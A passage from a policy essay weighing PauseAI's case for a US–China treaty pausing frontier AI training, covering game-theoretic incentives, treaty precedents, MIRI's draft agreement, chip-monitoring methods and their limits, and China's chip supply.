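| races | races | −5 | −20 |
| pauses | races | −14.5 | −28 |

At 5% the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries have a reason to sign and a reason to cheat. The treaty holds only if the penalty for cheating is greater than the 4.5 a country expects to gain by cheating, or if inspectors would stop it before it won.

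At a 20% risk, neither country gains by breaking a mutual pause, because racing alone gives −12 and keeping the agreement gives 0. However, a mutual race is also stable. A country that expects its rival to race will race too, even though it believes the risk is terrible, because racing gives −20 and pausing gives −28. Each country therefore needs assurance that the other will pause.

The higher the risk, the less confident a country needs to be that its rival will pause. In this game, a country should pause if it thinks the chance that the other will pause is greater than (1−q)/10q, where q is the risk. That threshold is 40% when the risk is 20%, and 90% when the risk is 10%. A government that accepted the 14% average of the researchers' estimates in PauseAI's FAQ would need to be about 61% confident that its rival would pause. If it accepted their 5% median instead, it would be back in the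 prisoner's dilemma, where no amount of confidence would justify pausing without penalties.

PauseAI's argument works if both governments believe the risk is high and trust the checks. If only one believes the risk is high, the other is still tempted to cheat, and the first knows this. Xi's remarks about human control and Trump's about minimal guardrails don't show how large either leader thinks the risk is.

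Changing the assumptions helps PauseAI's case in some ways. China is behind, so it may expect to lose the race. If it has a 30% chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 5%, a mutual race is worth −8.8 to China and −1.2 to the United States. China then has more to gain from a mutual pause, as the Supporter argues in Scott Alexander's dialogue. But a pause would freeze China in second place, which the game doesn't account for because it gives both countries 0 for a mutual pause.

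The game also assumes that one country racing alone is as dangerous as two. Holly Elmore expects a one-sided pause to make the world safer. If it cut the risk from 20% to below about 11%, a country would do better to pause even while its rival raced. This is the only version of the game here in which pausing is the better choice whether or not China agrees to a treaty.

### Treaties that PauseAI cites as precedents

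PauseAI argues that governments can agree to restrict a technology because they have done so before. It lists international agreements on chemical weapons, weather warfare, weapons in space and human cloning, among others.

PauseAI credits the Montreal Protocol of 1987 with cutting emissions of ozone-depleting substances by more than 99%. The protocol phased out CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Substitutes already existed for some uses, and chemical companies were developing others that they could expect to sell. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. No country could expect to gain global dominance by continuing to make CFCs after others stopped.

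A government that wants a frontier model for military or economic power has no such substitute. PauseAI's exemption for narrow AI would preserve only some of the benefits. PauseAI also argues that a pause is easier than many past bans because it wouldn't take away products that people already use. That argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now, because people now use models well above PauseAI's proposed limit every day.

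The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer parallel to an AI treaty, because it required rival powers to give up something that might help them win a war. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then secretly built up a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme only in 1992.

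PauseAI says that 185 countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention but doesn't mention that the Soviet Union breached it. Signing did little to ensure compliance because the convention had no inspectors. The treaty PauseAI wants would have them, so this isn't an argument against that treaty, but it does make the convention weaker evidence that such a treaty would work. The United States could also withstand the Soviet breach because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Anyone who expects AI to decide which country is dominant will doubt that the United States could withstand a similar breach of an AI treaty.

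### Whether pessimism makes a pause less likely

PauseAI's general reply to people who call a treaty impossible is that their pessimism can only act as a "self-fulfilling prophecy". It adds that even if AI is different from every technology that governments have managed to restrict, "everything that ever happened had a first time".

The game supports this reply when the risk is high. At a 20% risk, each government will race if it expects the other to race and pause if it expects the other to pause, so persuading people that a deal is possible could help produce one. At 5% it wouldn't, because each government would want to cheat even if it expected the other to pause.

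PauseAI also says that anyone who believes in the biggest risks and has no better plan should try even if success is unlikely. David Gould of PauseAI Australia put the chance of success at about 15%, though he has since raised his estimate. Odds like that are good enough to justify negotiating, which does little harm if it fails. They are a much weaker reason for America to stop first and hope that China follows, because, unless Elmore is right, America would have given up its lead for nothing if China didn't.

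## Whether a treaty could be enforced by monitoring computing power

For a treaty to deter cheating, governments must expect that others would catch violations early. PauseAI argues that this is possible because large training runs need chips that are scarce, expensive and hard to make.

### PauseAI's case for monitoring chips

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. At about $10,000 each, the chips alone cost about $250 million. PauseAI argues that developers can't easily hide computing on that scale, because it takes custom buildings and immense amounts of power.

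Only a few companies can make such chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits and cost about $200 million each. Germany's Zeiss makes their mirrors. TSMC in Taiwan makes roughly 90% of modern AI chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Governments could use any of these points in the supply chain to count new chips or cut off the supply. PauseAI points out that ASML's machines already have remote kill switches.

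PauseAI then wants governments to list every company and data centre that has AI chips, and to require new firmware, the software built into a chip. The firmware would stop a chip after a set amount of work unless a licensing authority renewed the chip's permission with a cryptographic key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds a global chip register and identity checks on buyers. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, is a co-author.

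The last step is punishment. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong* says that economic sanctions may be enough, but that "military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases".

### Ten ways to catch a cheat

PauseAI lists ten verification methods, which it takes from a 2024 paper on international AI agreements.

| What it detects | Method | How a cheat could evade it |
|---|---|---|
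| Hidden data centres | Satellite and infrared images | Camouflage the site or build underground |
| Hidden data centres | Energy monitoring | Mix the load with other heavy power use |
| Movement of chips | Customs records | Make the chips at home |
| Movement of chips | Financial intelligence | Pay through banks protected by privacy laws |
| Movement of chips | Chip location tracking | Disable the tracker or fake the location |
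| Production of chips | Factory inspections | Refuse entry |
| Use of chips | Data centre inspections | Refuse entry |
| Use of chips | Inspections of AI developers | Refuse entry |
| Use of chips | Automatic reports from chips | Alter the firmware |
| Any breach | Whistleblowers | Tell few people and intimidate them |

Other countries can use satellites, informants and some trade records without China's consent. These may reveal a building or a shipment, but only an informant is likely to reveal what the chips are computing. Inspectors need access to the site or the chips to check that routinely. Most of the listed methods therefore depend on China having signed the treaty, although a signatory that refused an inspection would at least alert the other signatories.

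### A draft treaty between the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a full treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of PauseAI's limit, and any further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

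Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Using fast, low-precision arithmetic, 16 chips would perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10^24. Scher and colleagues expect even this threshold to be hard to enforce, and chose it partly because smaller clusters are even harder to find.

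At the declared sites, inspectors would use tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the operator had reported it honestly. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Scher and colleagues want people on site because they think chip controls that could resist a determined state are two to five years away. PauseAI suggests that licensing firmware could be ready "within a year", but a government might easily disable a version built that quickly.

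The draft treaty is weaker when the suspected violator is the United States or China. A country could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 inspections a year in any one country. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The consensus rule would also let either country block an official finding that it had broken the treaty.

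Each country would still have its own intelligence services, and the draft asserts a right to pre-emptive self-defence. But attacking a nuclear power's data centres could start a war, so the threat is hard to believe. If China or the United States cheated, the most likely penalties are sanctions and the other side resuming training. The prospect of a rival resuming training deters cheating only if the rival would find out before the cheater had gained a large lead.

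A country could also openly leave the treaty and resume AI development on the chips it already had. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using existing AI. They estimate that if the world instead dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

### How small a hidden data centre could be

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three problems: preventing banned training on monitored chips, keeping new chips inside the monitoring system, and finding chips that are already hidden. They consider the first two solvable with current technology. Inspectors can cut the power to a facility they know about, and governments can track or halt production at the few relevant factories. Finding hidden chips is the hardest problem, because the signs that reveal a data centre are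 weaker when it is smaller.

| Measure | Where it stops working | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Below about 10,000 H100-equivalents | Smaller sites use ordinary chillers, like those at hospitals and supermarkets |
| Aircraft and drones | At about the same size | They see the same exteriors in more detail, and a state can close its airspace |
| Electricity records | Weaken below 10,000 and are of little use at 100 | A 100-kilowatt load resembles those of millions of businesses |
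| Informants, permits and sales records | No fixed size | Smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces |
| Inspection of declared sites | No fixed size | Inspectors already know where the chips are |
| Tracking of new chips | No fixed size | Tracking starts at the factory |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling equipment that looks too large for the building, while a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In one researcher's test, software for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

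Four misses are weak evidence for a limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the 10,000 figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. If a government were trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

There are also enough untraced chips to fill one. Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

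### How many chips a banned run needs

An H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations (FLOP) a second at standard precision. In training it might manage about 40% of that, or 4×10^14 FLOP a second. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the limit in PauseAI's proposal, takes about 2,900 chips for 100 days. A cluster of that many chips is less than a third of the size that satellites can reliably detect.

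PauseAI's example is outdated in the same way. An H100 is roughly three times as fast as an A100, so about 8,000 H100s could match the 25,000 A100s used to train GPT-4. PauseAI is right that the largest data centres are hard to hide, but a cheat could now exceed the limit in a much smaller one.

Leading models don't always need enormous training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 FLOP to train. A site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites could detect, could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days.

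Better algorithms reduce these numbers further. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continued, developers could match the result of today's 2,900-chip run with about 480 chips after one year, 80 after two and 13 after three, which would be below MIRI's 16-chip threshold for monitoring. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use, reaching that threshold would take nearly five years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

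However, both rates come from years in which researchers worked freely, published many of their results and tested ideas on ever larger computers. PauseAI's proposed limits on algorithm and hardware research should slow this progress. PauseAI cites existing government bans on some information, such as child sexual abuse material, as a precedent for controlling software.

MIRI's draft has a more detailed plan, which would prohibit research into much more efficient training, better AI chips and ways of spreading a training run across many small sites. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough for officials to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. They admit that a handful of people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers could escape notice. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts lower the training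 limit as efficiency improves. This would keep the rule up to date, but inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters.

A newer difficulty is that existing models can help with AI research. MIRI's draft lets people keep using them because MIRI judged that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance superintelligence. Models now do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. A pause that left them running would therefore need inspectors to check what people were using them for, as well as whether anyone was training new ones. Scher and colleagues expected monitoring use to be more invasive and were unsure how well it would work.

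### Whether Western governments control the chip supply

PauseAI claims that the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control the supply chain "strongly enough to prevent uncooperative states from obtaining GPUs", the processors used for most AI training. This claim is out of date for China. PauseAI's page on chokepoints relies on a June 2024 report that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make AI chips but that too many were faulty. By June 2026, the Chinese chip designers Huawei and Cambricon were set to dominate the country's AI server market, Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*. Analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90% of that market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

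Chinese chipmakers' large market share is partly due to Nvidia's retreat, so it doesn't mean that China has plenty of chips. Memory is still a bottleneck. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory in volume by late November. But Huawei was shipping its own without naming the manufacturer, so PauseAI's list of three dominant suppliers may no longer cover all the memory used in Chinese AI chips.

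Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million frontier chips to Chinese owners. If they were as powerful as H100s, carrying out the 10^25 run in secret would take only about a quarter of one per cent of them. Western control of new supplies can limit how fast China's stock grows, but it can't reveal what China does with the chips it has. The treaty would need inspectors in Chinese data centres and factories to find that out.

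Smuggling and rented computing weaken Western control further. Until the United States tightened its rules on 19 November 2026, Chinese companies could use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control agency, said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS 2026). Advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers might pass the chips on, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

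The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to rented chips. That supports PauseAI's view that chips give governments leverage. But Moonshot would still be releasing models, so cutting off access looks like it would slow a Chinese company without stopping it.

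Muhammad Amir, a researcher in international relations, takes a harsher view in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. Within a year of tighter American controls, he writes, SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone, so Chinese capability "migrated rather than disappeared". He also argues that inspectors can't examine an AI model the way they can a nuclear site. The treaty proposals avoid part of that problem by having inspectors check chips, which are physical objects made in few factories. Amir also asks whether Washington would accept a freeze if it couldn't confirm that Beijing was honouring it. The proposals leave that question open, because a hidden site of a few thousand chips would be so hard to find.

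### Evasion inside China

China's government might also sign in good faith but fail to control its own companies and officials. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, relies on national regulators that are independent enough from politicians. In China, regulators answer to the Communist Party, and local officials gain money and prestige when companies in their area succeed. During a national campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. That changed only when the central government sent in its own inspectors.

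An AI developer could evade a treaty's limit on computing power by buying chips on the grey market, tampering with their firmware, or training several models that each stay under the limit and then combining them into a stronger one. Its local government could protect it by delaying inspections or filtering the information that reached Beijing.

The best reply is to make the treaty depend less on local regulators. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects civilian nuclear sites in China alongside Chinese agencies, and MIRI's draft would put American inspectors in Chinese data centres. Beijing could also send its own inspection teams, as it did to check on pollution. These inspections would help if a company or province were cheating against Beijing's wishes, but if Beijing itself were cheating, its control over companies and officials would make that easier to hide.

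### How much policing a long pause would need

Matthew Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that a lasting ban would probably require a global police state. He expected that developers would eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which cost around $1 million when he wrote. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. He reasoned that even if a ban made hardware ten times as expensive, about a decade of progress could cancel the increase. Algorithms would keep improving too, and much of that work takes only small experiments and shared ideas. To stop it, governments would have to police what people ordinarily regard as free speech.

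Scher and colleagues accept much of the premise. They write that if algorithms keep improving at the historical rate, consumer computers will eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. They want to restrict research now so that governments never have to choose between that monitoring and the danger. They also argue that continuing to develop AI is the greater threat to freedom, because whoever controlled a superintelligence, possibly ten people or fewer, could gain unrivalled power. That reply has less force for Barnett, who thought the evidence for an AI catastrophe was too weak to justify such a regime.

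PauseAI's ban would probably have to last at least a decade. Today's 2,900-chip run would still need more than 16 chips after ten years only if efficiency improved by no more than about 1.7 times a year. Research restrictions would have to slow progress to that rate from the sixfold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated, or governments would have to start monitoring computers that ordinary people and small businesses own.
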